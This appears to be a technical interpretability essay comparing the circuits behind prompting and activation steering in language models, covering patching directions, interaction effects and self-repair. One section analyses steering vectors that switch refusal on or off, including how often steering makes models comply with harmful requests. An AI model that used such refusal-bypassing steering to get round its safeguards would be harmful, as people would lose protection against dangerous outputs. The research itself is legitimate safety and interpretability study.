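$$\mathrm{IE}(u,v) \approx (u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{base}})^{\top}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\, m\!\left(H_{\text{base}} + \frac{i}{T}\,\alpha S\right)}{\partial x_v}$$

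$H_{\text{base}}$ contains the base run's states at the steering layer for all tokens, and $S$ is the steering vector repeated at every token. At each of the $T$ steps, the model runs with a fraction of the full steering strength. Cheng and colleagues used ten steps.

The formula approximates the effect of replacing $u$'s base contribution to $v$ with its steered one. It can differ from an exact patch even with many steps, because each step moves the whole run toward the steered state and the gradient therefore comes from a partly steered model. For example, if the margin is the product of two signals that each go from 0 to 1, patching either signal into the base run has no effect, because the other is still 0. Resetting either one to 0 in the steered run lowers the margin by 1. The gradient estimate is 0.5 for each. The formula can therefore flag edges that work only together, which patching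 single edges into the base run would miss.

It makes sense to rank all edges by gradient, then patch a few hundred of the highest-ranked ones exactly, in both directions. Patching a random sample of low-ranked edges as well shows how often the gradient misses an edge that matters. The approximation seems good enough. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose heads with either a plain gradient estimate or exact patches, steering success averaged 40% either way. But exact patching found better circuits than integrated gradients on some of the six simple tasks that Hanna and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small.

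### The circuits behind steered refusal

Cheng and colleagues used their formula to find circuits for steered refusal, a behavior that a vector can reliably switch on or off. Their runs had the same text and differed only in the vector, so they didn't have to align tokens.

They scored edges over whole responses. They generated a response with the steered model, then ran the model on that text with and without the vector. At each position, they compared the two runs' top tokens. If the top token was "cannot" in the steered run and "can" in the base run, the margin was the logit of "cannot" minus the logit of "can". They skipped positions where both runs had the same top token, because the margin there is zero. They did the same with responses from the unsteered model, then averaged each edge's score over the remaining positions and all responses. They kept only requests on which steering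 changed the behavior, which left 80 of 100 harmful requests and 99 of 100 harmless ones for Gemma 2 2B.

To build a circuit, they took the highest-scoring edges and dropped any that were not on a path from the steering layer to the output. They then steered the model with every other edge set to its base value. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the steering effect that survives:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

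where $m(C)$ is the margin with only circuit $C$ active, $m(M)$ the margin in the full steered run, and $m(\varnothing)$ the margin in the base run. About a tenth of the edges were enough for an average faithfulness of 85%:

| Model | Steering layer | Edges from that layer on | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
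| Qwen 3 8B | 20 | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The edges outside a circuit had almost no effect by themselves, so most of the steering effect passes through a limited part of the model. However, 16,100 edges are still far too many to interpret one by one.

They repeated the search in Gemma and Llama with the two trained refusal vectors. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the size of the smaller circuit, and found about 90% or more between smaller and larger circuits. This fits the earlier result that each vector kept most of its effect when it could act only through another vector's circuit.

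The circuits are this similar even though the vectors have low cosine similarity. Part of the explanation may be that most of the vectors' entries hardly matter. Cheng and colleagues could set about 85% of the entries to zero in Gemma, and about 96% in Llama, and keep most of the effect. The remaining entries overlapped across vectors more than expected by chance.

Some of the similarity between circuits may come from how the vectors were made. All three were added at the same layer, and the trained vectors' examples of compliance with harmful requests were responses generated with the difference-of-means vector. The random circuits that Cheng and colleagues used for comparison are also a weak baseline, since randomly chosen edges rarely form a complete path to the output. A circuit of equal size for an unrelated behavior would be a stronger baseline.

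The study has no prompted condition, and it used a refusal instruction only to generate training responses. Its circuits also begin at the steering layer, so they leave out the earlier layers, where a prompted run starts processing its instruction.

### The missing comparison

We could use the instruction from Cheng and colleagues' training data, "Treat the following question as dangerous and refuse." The prompted run would receive this instruction followed by a harmless request. The base and steered runs would receive the same request after neutral text of the same length as the instruction, and we would add the vector only in the steered run. We would then find one circuit for prompting and one for steering, and test each circuit on both.

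For the prompted circuit, the gradient steps have to go from the neutral text to the instruction, which Hanna and colleagues do by blending the token vectors of the two inputs. Every step on the steered side is a real run with a weaker vector, but a blend of "refuse" and a filler word corresponds to no real prompt, so the estimates for the prompted circuit need more exact checks. Both circuits should have the same number of edges, and both routes should use the same fixed responses and the same pair of candidate tokens at each position. Otherwise, the circuits could differ because they explain different changes in the output.

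The share of edges that the two circuits have in common is weak evidence, though it is easier to measure. If a signal travels along a chain of ten edges, a circuit with only nine of them has 90% overlap with the chain but transmits nothing. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from plain gradients and from integrated gradients both contained most of the components in known circuits, yet differed in faithfulness. Overlap can also be high because both routes need general-purpose edges, such as those from late MLPs to the output. If the model has parallel paths, overlap can be low between two circuits that work equally well.

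Cross-use tests the circuits directly. Suppose the faithfulness scores come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Edges left active | Prompted run | Steered run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted circuit | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Steered circuit | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Circuit for another behavior | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Most of the vector's effect can pass through the prompted circuit, but the steered circuit lacks something the prompted run depends on, possibly the connections that read the instruction. To check, we can leave all edges before the merge layer at their prompted values and apply the steered circuit only from that layer on. If the score rises from 0.34 to about 0.8, the signal reaches the merge layer differently in the two runs but passes through similar connections afterward. If the score stays low, the prompted run also depends on later components that the steered run doesn't.

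In these tests, each active edge carries the value from its own run. High scores would show that both routes can use the same edges, but the values on those edges could still differ. We can test this for the most important edges by swapping their values between the prompted and steered runs.

### Attention scores as a likely difference

Cheng and colleagues removed the vector's influence on the attention scores, on the values that heads copy, and on the MLPs, one at a time. To freeze the attention scores, they ran the model without steering on the text so far, stored the scores, and used them in a steered pass to choose the next token. They then recorded how much the share of responses that bypassed refusal changed, averaged over three models and two sets of requests:

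| Influence of the vector that they removed | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| On attention scores, at every layer | 8.83 |
| On attention values, at every layer | 64.00 |
| On attention values, direct part only | 47.00 |
| On MLP inputs, direct part only | 45.17 |

The direct part excludes changes that the vector causes through earlier heads and MLPs. Freezing the attention scores made steering 3 to 15 points less effective, depending on the model and the requests, so refusal steering works mostly through what the heads copy. Edges into queries and keys were also a small share of the top edges in the circuits for the difference-of-means vector: none in Gemma, 5.8% in Qwen and 7.5% in Llama.

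The frozen scores came from text that the steered model had already begun to write, so they could still reflect a word such as "sorry". A small effect is also to be expected because Cheng and colleagues added the vector at every token. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it picks up roughly the same amount of the vector wherever it attends. In their derivation, the vector adds a fixed direction to each head's output, and attention affects only the size of that contribution, because the model rescales the stream by different amounts at different positions.

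The result may therefore not hold for a vector added at one token, because that vector can affect later tokens only through heads that attend to that position.

A prompted run depends on attention in the same way. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the word "Spanish" in the prompted run, but in the base run gives only 10% to the filler word in that position. If we freeze the attention scores at their base values, the head copies one-sixth as much from "Spanish" as before. *Steer Like the LLM* describes prompting as steering with a different intervention at each token, and it matters more which tokens a head reads from when they carry different signals. The exact match that Zhu and Zhu proved also relies on a change in attention. The refusal vectors seem to depend little on such changes.

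We can test how much each run depends on attention scores by freezing the scores in both runs, starting at each layer in turn. I expect the prompted run to lose more of its behavior when the freeze starts early, at layers where the model still attends to the instruction. If the runs share a mechanism after the merge layer, a freeze that starts there should affect them about equally. We need to run the test with the steering vector added at one token and again with it added at every token, since the choice of positions could by itself make steering look independent of attention scores.

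### The circuit may depend on the kind of prompt

All of this assumes that prompting has a single circuit to compare with steering. Davidson and colleagues compared the heads that matter for instructions with those that matter for demonstrations, on about 50 simple tasks. They used the function-vector method, ranking heads by how much each head's average output improves the answer to an uninformative prompt, and kept the top 20 for each kind of prompt.

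Only 7 of the 20 heads appeared on both lists in Llama 3.2 3B, and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. These counts were the same before and after instruction training. Two random sets of 20 heads from the larger model's 1,024 would share about 0.4 heads on average, so the overlap is small but well above chance. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs for instructions and demonstrations were also more similar. We would expect this if the two kinds of prompt start on separate routes and partly converge.

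Davidson and colleagues then built function vectors from the instruction heads' outputs on demonstration prompts, and from the demonstration heads' outputs on instruction prompts. Both kinds worked less well than vectors built from each set of heads on its own type of prompt, but the first kind usually lost less accuracy. Vectors from unrelated heads did no better than no vector. The instruction heads therefore seem to play some part in learning from demonstrations, and a larger one than the demonstration heads play in following instructions.

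The cutoff at 20 heads may exaggerate the separation. Instruction heads had much smaller individual effects, which suggests that the effect is spread across more heads, and a list of 20 would omit many of them. Davidson and colleagues also say that their results can't rule out a common task representation that function vectors don't capture.

A comparison with steering should therefore include both instruction and demonstration prompts. Shih and colleagues' function vectors might share more with a demonstration prompt than with an instruction, because they come from demonstrations. The two prompted circuits also give a baseline for judging the steered one. If the steered circuit preserves 60% of an instruction's effect, it is a better match than that figure suggests when the demonstration circuit preserves only 55%.

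## Why the same patch gives different results in different runs

Copying a head's output from the prompted run into the base run may restore much of the Spanish, while resetting the same head in the prompted run changes almost nothing. Both tests switch the head between the same two values. The results differ because the rest of the model is in its base state in the first test and its prompted state in the second.

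*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) shows how to measure this dependence. Its experiments compare pairs of prompts, but its definitions apply to any two runs, including a base run and a steered one.

### Two indirect effects and an interaction

Let $a$ be the condition that produces the behavior, which can be the instruction or the steering vector, and $a'$ the base condition. $M$ is the component we patch, and $Y$ is the margin. The component and the rest of the model can each be in either state, which gives four runs. The margins below are those of the head in the earlier recovery-score example:

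| Run | Rest of the model | Component | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y(a')$ | base | base | −2 |
| $Y(a', M(a))$ | base | prompted | 1 |
| $Y(a, M(a'))$ | prompted | base | 5 |
| $Y(a)$ | prompted | prompted | 6 |

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain from copying the component's prompted output into the base run:

$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') = 1 - (-2) = 3$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the loss from resetting the component in the prompted run:

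$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = 6 - 5 = 1$$

The interaction effect (INT) is the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = 6 - 1 - 5 - 2 = -2$$

Denoising therefore measures the pure effect, and noising measures the pure effect plus the interaction. We can also calculate the interaction, as a share of the gap between the runs, by subtracting both recovery scores from 1: 1 − 0.375 − 0.875 = −0.25.

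The names vary between papers. Judea Pearl introduced the term "natural indirect effect" for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. The indirect effects that Vig and colleagues measured are also pure in this sense. When comparing published values, checking which run received the patch is safer than relying on the name.

The residual stream and the other heads in the same layer carry information around every component in a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this information the component's bypass. Later layers receive the sum of the component's output and its bypass, so how they respond to one can depend on the other.

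### Redundant and jointly necessary components

Take two components, A and B, that are both 0 in the base run and both 1 in the full run. The full run can be the prompted or the steered one. The output may need only one of them, need both, or add up their contributions:

| | Either is enough | Both are necessary | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base run with A set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
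| Full run with A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PIE of A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| NIE of A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| INT of A | −1 | 1 | 0 |

As before, removing A finds nothing if either component is enough, and restoring A finds nothing if both are necessary. (In the earlier max(A, B) example, each run switched on only one of the two.)

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the second case with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the head's output in a prompt of random words has no effect because "Peace" is missing. Removing the head's output in the original prompt prevents the circuit from producing "Prize".

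*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the edges of a circuit by whether noising, denoising or both find them. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, where a component needs all of its inputs. Edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, where one input is enough. Edges that both find belong to what the paper calls ADDER gates, where the inputs add up.

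They checked this in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. In AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. In OR gates, removing one did little damage. In ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The check is partly circular, since the same kind of single-edge removal had helped sort the edges. The method also needs circuits of about equal size from the two directions. Otherwise, some ADDER edges appear only in the larger circuit and look like AND or OR edges.

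### How far the two directions can disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

$\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the base run and the full run, and $\delta_B$ is the change in its bypass. $\Psi$ is the margin as a function of the residual stream $z$, and the last factor is $\Psi$'s maximum curvature in the region between the four runs.

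Suppose the component adds $m$ to a single number in the stream, the bypass adds $b$, and the margin is $(m+b)^2$. If the number starts at zero, the pure effect is $m^2$, the natural effect is $m^2 + 2mb$, and the interaction is $2mb$. Doubling both $m$ and $b$ quadruples the interaction. If the margin were $m+b$ instead, the interaction would be zero for any $m$ and $b$.

To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each effect and compared the rankings. In indirect object identification, the model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it reads that a war lasted from 1517 to "15" and should complete the year with a number above 17.

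| Task and model | Difference between the two prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | one word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | the two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | new names throughout, none repeated | 0.509 |
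| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium | new names throughout, none repeated | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 XL | last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.10 |

The proposed explanation for the pattern is how similar the prompts are. That fits the two versions of the indirect object task, but the greater-than prompts differ only in two digits and still give a low correlation. So how similar two prompts look doesn't reliably predict the size of the interaction.

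Low rank correlations can also exaggerate the problem, because many heads have effects near zero and their order means little. But some of the most important heads in the indirect object task also moved a long way. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the values below are in logits:

| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1 | 12 |
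| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | favors the wrong name | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | 144 | 144 |

The base prompt partly explains why restoring L5H5 or L8H6 does so little. All its names are new, so "Mary" does not appear in it, and a signal to ignore the repeated name can't help later heads copy "Mary". In our translation example, the base run still contains the word "dog", so interactions of this kind should be weaker.

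The sign of INT does not show what kind of relationship a head has with the others. L5H5 and L10H7 both have positive values, but L5H5 helps the task and L10H7 harms it. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the main name-copying heads, the effects of three other heads stayed about the same, even though the negative values of those three suggest that they duplicate the name-copying heads.

Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, where the right circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, every interaction was below 0.00001, so a method can pass these tests even if it can't handle larger interactions.

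### Groups of components

Single-component effects don't necessarily predict what happens when we patch several components at once. When we remove two components, the total loss is

$$\mathrm{NIE}(A) + \mathrm{NIE}(B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A,B)$$

where xINT is the interaction between the two removals. For the redundant pair above, this gives 0 + 0 + 1. For the jointly necessary pair, it gives 1 + 1 − 1. The signs are the opposite of those for INT, so a report needs to state which quantity it uses.

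On the greater-than task, removing the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the two MLPs partly do the same work.

Interactions between larger groups can be even stronger. On the indirect object task, removing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Removing just the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, so these heads help when the circuit is intact. When the circuit is missing, they push the model toward the wrong name, so removing them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. The result held on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so it isn't due to a few unusual prompts.

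Faithfulness doesn't measure what the rest of the model does without the circuit. To test whether the prompted and steered runs use the same circuit, we should therefore also reset the prompted run's circuit in the steered run, and vice versa, while leaving everything else active.

Redundancy can also make two circuits look different by chance. A search that removes edges can reproduce the output by keeping only one edge from each OR gate, and which edge it keeps can depend on the search order or the random starting values. Chen and colleagues repeated their searches with 30 random seeds and found that the circuits varied less with noising and denoising combined than with noising alone. Before interpreting low overlap between a prompted and a steered circuit, we should therefore repeat the search on the prompted run and measure how much the resulting circuits overlap with one another.

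Testing every group is impractical, since 20 candidate heads form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs fewer runs in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They remove one chosen group and measure how much more each remaining head matters afterward, which takes two patched runs per head. They prove that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed group, including those that involve three or more heads. But interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

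The same problem can occur with pairs. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) use the example of an output that is 1 when an odd number of three inputs are on. If one input is random, knowing the other two doesn't help predict the output, so some standard measures give every pair an interaction of zero, even though the three inputs together determine the output. For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues instead record the strongest redundancy and the strongest joint effect across all states of the other components. This would suit our comparison, because two heads could be redundant in the prompted run and jointly necessary in the steered one.

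### The same component in a prompted and a steered run

No published study seems to have measured these interactions in prompted and steered runs with matched behavior, so what follows is inference from the definitions and the results above.

If the two runs have the same margin, the two directions of patching isolate different causes of a difference in effect. When we copy a component's value from the prompted or the steered run into the base run, its surroundings are the same in both cases, so any difference between the two pure effects must come from the component's own output. When we instead reset the component to its base value in both runs, any difference between the two natural effects must come from the rest of the model.

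A head could therefore look shared in one direction and separate in the other. Take these invented margins, with a base run at −2:

| | Prompted run | Steered run |
|---|---|---|
| Full run | 6 | 6 |
| Base run with the head's output copied in | 1 | 1 |
| Full run with the head reset | 5 | 0 |
| PIE | 3 | 3 |
| NIE | 1 | 6 |
| INT | −2 | 3 |

We would conclude from the copies into the base run that the head does the same thing in both runs, but we might conclude from the resets that only steering depends on it. The head's output has the same effect in both cases, but the prompted run may have another component that can produce that effect. In the steered run, later layers may need the head's output together with something else the vector supplies.

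Resets may also weaken the effect equally in the prompted and steered runs, even though only the prompted value produces the effect when patched into the base run. The steered value might then need the rest of the steered state to have an effect.

I expect interactions to be larger in steered runs than in most of the prompt pairs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested. The vectors that Shih and colleagues used were many times larger than the change the prompt made at the same site. Such a vector becomes part of the bypass of every later component at that token, and through normalization it changes how strongly those components respond to everything else. But the limit above is only an upper limit, so a large vector may still produce a small interaction.

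The way researchers select heads also adds bias. Shih and colleagues chose heads for their function vectors using a test on shuffled prompts, which measures a pure effect. A head that works only together with others would score poorly on this test, even if it is necessary in the prompted run. Comparing the selected heads with those necessary in a prompted run would therefore mix a difference in patching direction with a difference in mechanism.

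### Measuring the interaction in both runs

Computing INT requires no extra runs, because the six patches from the layer sweep already include both directions for the prompted and the steered run. We can therefore report PIE, NIE and INT for each component in both runs. We should report the spread along with each average, because positive and negative interactions on different items can cancel. For 22 of the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts was larger than its average.

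Computing INT from margins is better than computing it from probabilities. Suppose a component and its bypass each add 3 to the log-odds of Spanish, starting from −2. The log-odds in the four runs are −2, 1, 1 and 4, so the interaction is zero. The probabilities are 0.12, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.98, which give an interaction of −0.36. This makes the component look redundant, but only because a probability can't rise above 1.

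In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) studied small transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly to follow a path through a graph. To make the model move one step further, they changed its internal state with a trained linear map, which is more flexible than a fixed vector. They then patched the attention patterns of four heads in both directions between the steered and unsteered runs.

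Copying the steered attention patterns into the unsteered run raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, a pure effect of 22.4 percentage points. Copying the unsteered patterns into the steered run lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%, a natural effect of 31.6 points. The difference between the two effects is an interaction of 9.2 points. Its exact size means little because these figures are accuracies, but the ceiling at 100% is unlikely to explain why it is positive, since a ceiling would tend to make it negative. The attention patterns seem to raise accuracy more when combined with other parts of the steered state.

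In the same study, a 2.6-billion-parameter language model called Ouro showed almost no interaction on a different task. It answered 251 of 256 questions correctly with steering and none without it. Patching only the steered patterns into the unsteered run raised its score to 248, and patching the unsteered patterns into the steered run lowered its score to zero. Such close agreement between the two patches is much stronger evidence that the patterns carry the steering effect than either result alone.

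Gradient estimates can't replace exact patches here. Cheng and colleagues' formula gives each of two signals a score of 0.5 whether they are jointly necessary or redundant, where redundant signals produce the output $A + B - AB$. They also scored edges with the steered and base runs exchanged, but this doesn't separate the two cases either, because it covers roughly the same range of partly steered states.

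When INT is large, we can change the component gradually to see where the interaction arises. We set the component to

$$M_s = M(a') + s\,[M(a) - M(a')]$$

for values of $s$ from 0 to 1, once in the base run and once in the full run. At each $s$, the interaction is the margin's rise from $s=0$ in the full run minus its rise in the base run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for six heads in the indirect object task and found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change.

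If the interaction instead appears suddenly near $s=1$, the result depends on a threshold that a slightly different activation might not reach. A small difference between the prompted and steered values could then make the same head look necessary in one run and irrelevant in the other. Repeating the test with a weaker prompt and a weaker vector would show whether the disagreement persists.

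## When other components compensate for a patch

When we reset a head to its base value, later components may make up for part of the lost effect. This compensation, or self-repair, makes the head look less important than it is. Self-repair can also be stronger in one run than the other, even if the prompted and steered runs use the head in the same way.

### Direct and total effect

A head at the last token can raise the margin between "perro" and "dog" by writing toward "perro" directly in the residual stream or by supplying information that later components use. Its direct effect includes only the first. We compute this by multiplying the head's output by the model's output matrix, keeping the final normalization at its original scale, and subtracting the score for "dog" from the score for "perro". The total effect is the change in the margin when we reset the head and let all later components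 respond.

If no later component responded, the margin would fall by exactly the direct effect we removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the departure from this:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after the removal, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

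This is a net figure. It would also be 0.3 if one later component made up 0.4 and another contributed 0.1 less because it depends on the head's output.

The comparison works best for late components at the last token. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect*, a component at any other token can affect the answer only through later attention heads, so its direct effect is zero however much the model depends on it. In the model they studied, early layers also had almost no direct effect, even though removing them did a lot of damage.

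### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and opposing neurons

Wang and colleagues first reported compensation in 2022, in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. When they removed the heads that copy the right name, other heads took over some of the copying. The researchers called these backup heads and suspected that they came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so could favor models with redundant parts.

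McGrath and colleagues found the same behavior, which they named the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model from Google DeepMind. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer.

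Late MLP layers also compensated. They normally lowered the logit of the model's preferred token, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted this token was removed. For removals in the middle layers, the two responses together offset about 70% of the drop in that logit.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between tokens. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

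Part of the repair needs no response from any head or MLP. The final normalization divides the stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number, $S'$. If no later component changes its output, the right token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

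If the logit is 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02 in the earlier example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale would therefore be enough to explain the whole repair. The distortion is smaller for a margin of 6, where the first term adds only 0.12.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough, and elsewhere give it as a share of the self-repair instead.

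The other mechanism they found is a small number of opposing neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts $0.7x$. If we remove the head, the neuron stops subtracting, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most usually lowered the correct token's logit before the removal and lowered it less afterward. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and none was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

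The interaction effect can be zero even when a neuron counteracts the head. In the example, copying the head's output into the base run raises the logit by $0.3x$, and resetting it in the full run lowers the logit by $0.3x$. The two effects are the same size, but both leave out 70% of the head's direct contribution. We therefore have to measure compensation separately.

### Every ablation as a dose

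Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single mechanism, whereas Rushing and Nanda concluded that it probably doesn't. They say the components that seem to compensate after a removal were already responding to the removed component in the normal run. A single removal can't show this, because a backup becoming active and an opposing component reducing its opposition both look like an increase, so they changed the component in steps.

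Ahmad and colleagues had models judge whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that was worded the same except for one fact. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, one or two neurons carried just over half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. They call these neurons the core.

Let $m$ be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on a statement and on its partner, and let $\Delta$ be the partner's activation minus the statement's. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

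$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint value, which carries no information about the verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to its partner's value.

The standard ways of removing a component apply doses that the researcher hasn't chosen. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of $2m/\Delta$, which is neutral only if the midpoint is zero. Setting it to its average gives a neutral dose over a balanced dataset, but on single pairs the dose reached 5.1 in size, because $\Delta$ can be very small. Copying its value from a random statement in the same dataset gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether that statement has the same verdict. The same removal method can therefore make no change on one item and a complete swap on another, which may explain some of the noise in earlier studies.

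To measure the contribution $E_r$ of a later unit $r$, Ahmad and colleagues gave $r$ the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core dosed in both runs, and recorded how much the margin for the right verdict fell. A negative contribution means that $r$ works against the right verdict. The contributions followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

$\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes at the neutral dose, using information that doesn't come through the core. $\gamma_r$ is the strength and sign of the unit's response to the core. If $\gamma_r$ is positive, the unit is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls.

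One neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, whose output weights affect the score of "false", has $\mathrm{own}_r = -1.779$ and $\gamma_r = -1.162$ on true statements:

| Dose | State of the core | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | unchanged | −1.779 − 1.162 = −2.94 |
| 0 | neutral | −1.78 |
| −1 | partner's value | −1.779 + 1.162 = −0.62 |

The measured values at the two ends were −2.86 and −0.50. The neuron works against the right verdict throughout, including at the neutral dose. Neutralizing the core raises the neuron's contribution by 1.16, so a before-and-after comparison would misclassify it as a backup.

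Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units downstream of the core, which were either single neurons or directions in the outputs of heads and MLPs. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The team fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model.

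The test was also repeated on the heads of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They include five of the seven reachable heads that Wang and colleagues had labeled as backups. This is fairly strong evidence that some well-known backup heads respond proportionally to the name-copying heads even when those heads are intact.

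### How far the law reaches

The evidence supports a smooth response more strongly than a linear one. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, where almost any smooth curve would fit well, and a quadratic curve had a much smaller error than a straight line. But the curvature is slight, and allowing for it hardly changes the slopes.

The law breaks down beyond a dose of −1. For the Qwen neuron, the line predicts contributions of 1.71, 4.03 and 6.36 at doses of −3, −5 and −7, but the measured values were 2.93, 3.95 and 4.08. The response first rises faster than the line and then levels off. Most of the units deviated from their lines somewhere beyond full inversion, and Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1.

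The main experiments cover one kind of question and read the answer at a single token, so they don't show whether the law holds when a model generates longer text. The units were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for a model's components in general. The results also don't rule out true backups that do nothing until another component is removed.

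The claim to have found the mechanism of self-repair seems too strong, because the counterweights restored only about 6% to 11% of the margin that the interventions erased in the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. Other components may follow the same law, but these experiments don't establish that.

Rescaling by normalization may also explain some of the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But removing a component often reduces the norm of the residual stream, while replacing an activation with its value from the paired run doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say their figure doesn't carry over to removals.

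### Two wrong conclusions about the prompted and steered runs

Compensation can hide a component that both runs share. Suppose a head adds 3 to the margin in each run, and later components restore 2.7 of that when we reset the head. The margin falls from 6 to 5.7 in each run. With a base margin of −2, the recovery score is 0.96, so the head fails the necessity test in both runs and we would drop it from the shared mechanism.

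Alternatively, the model may compensate in only one run, which makes a shared component look like a difference. Take a head with the same direct effect in both runs (the numbers are invented):

| | Prompted run | Steered run |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the head | 3 | 3 |
| Made up by later components | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in the margin after a reset | 0.5 | 2.5 |

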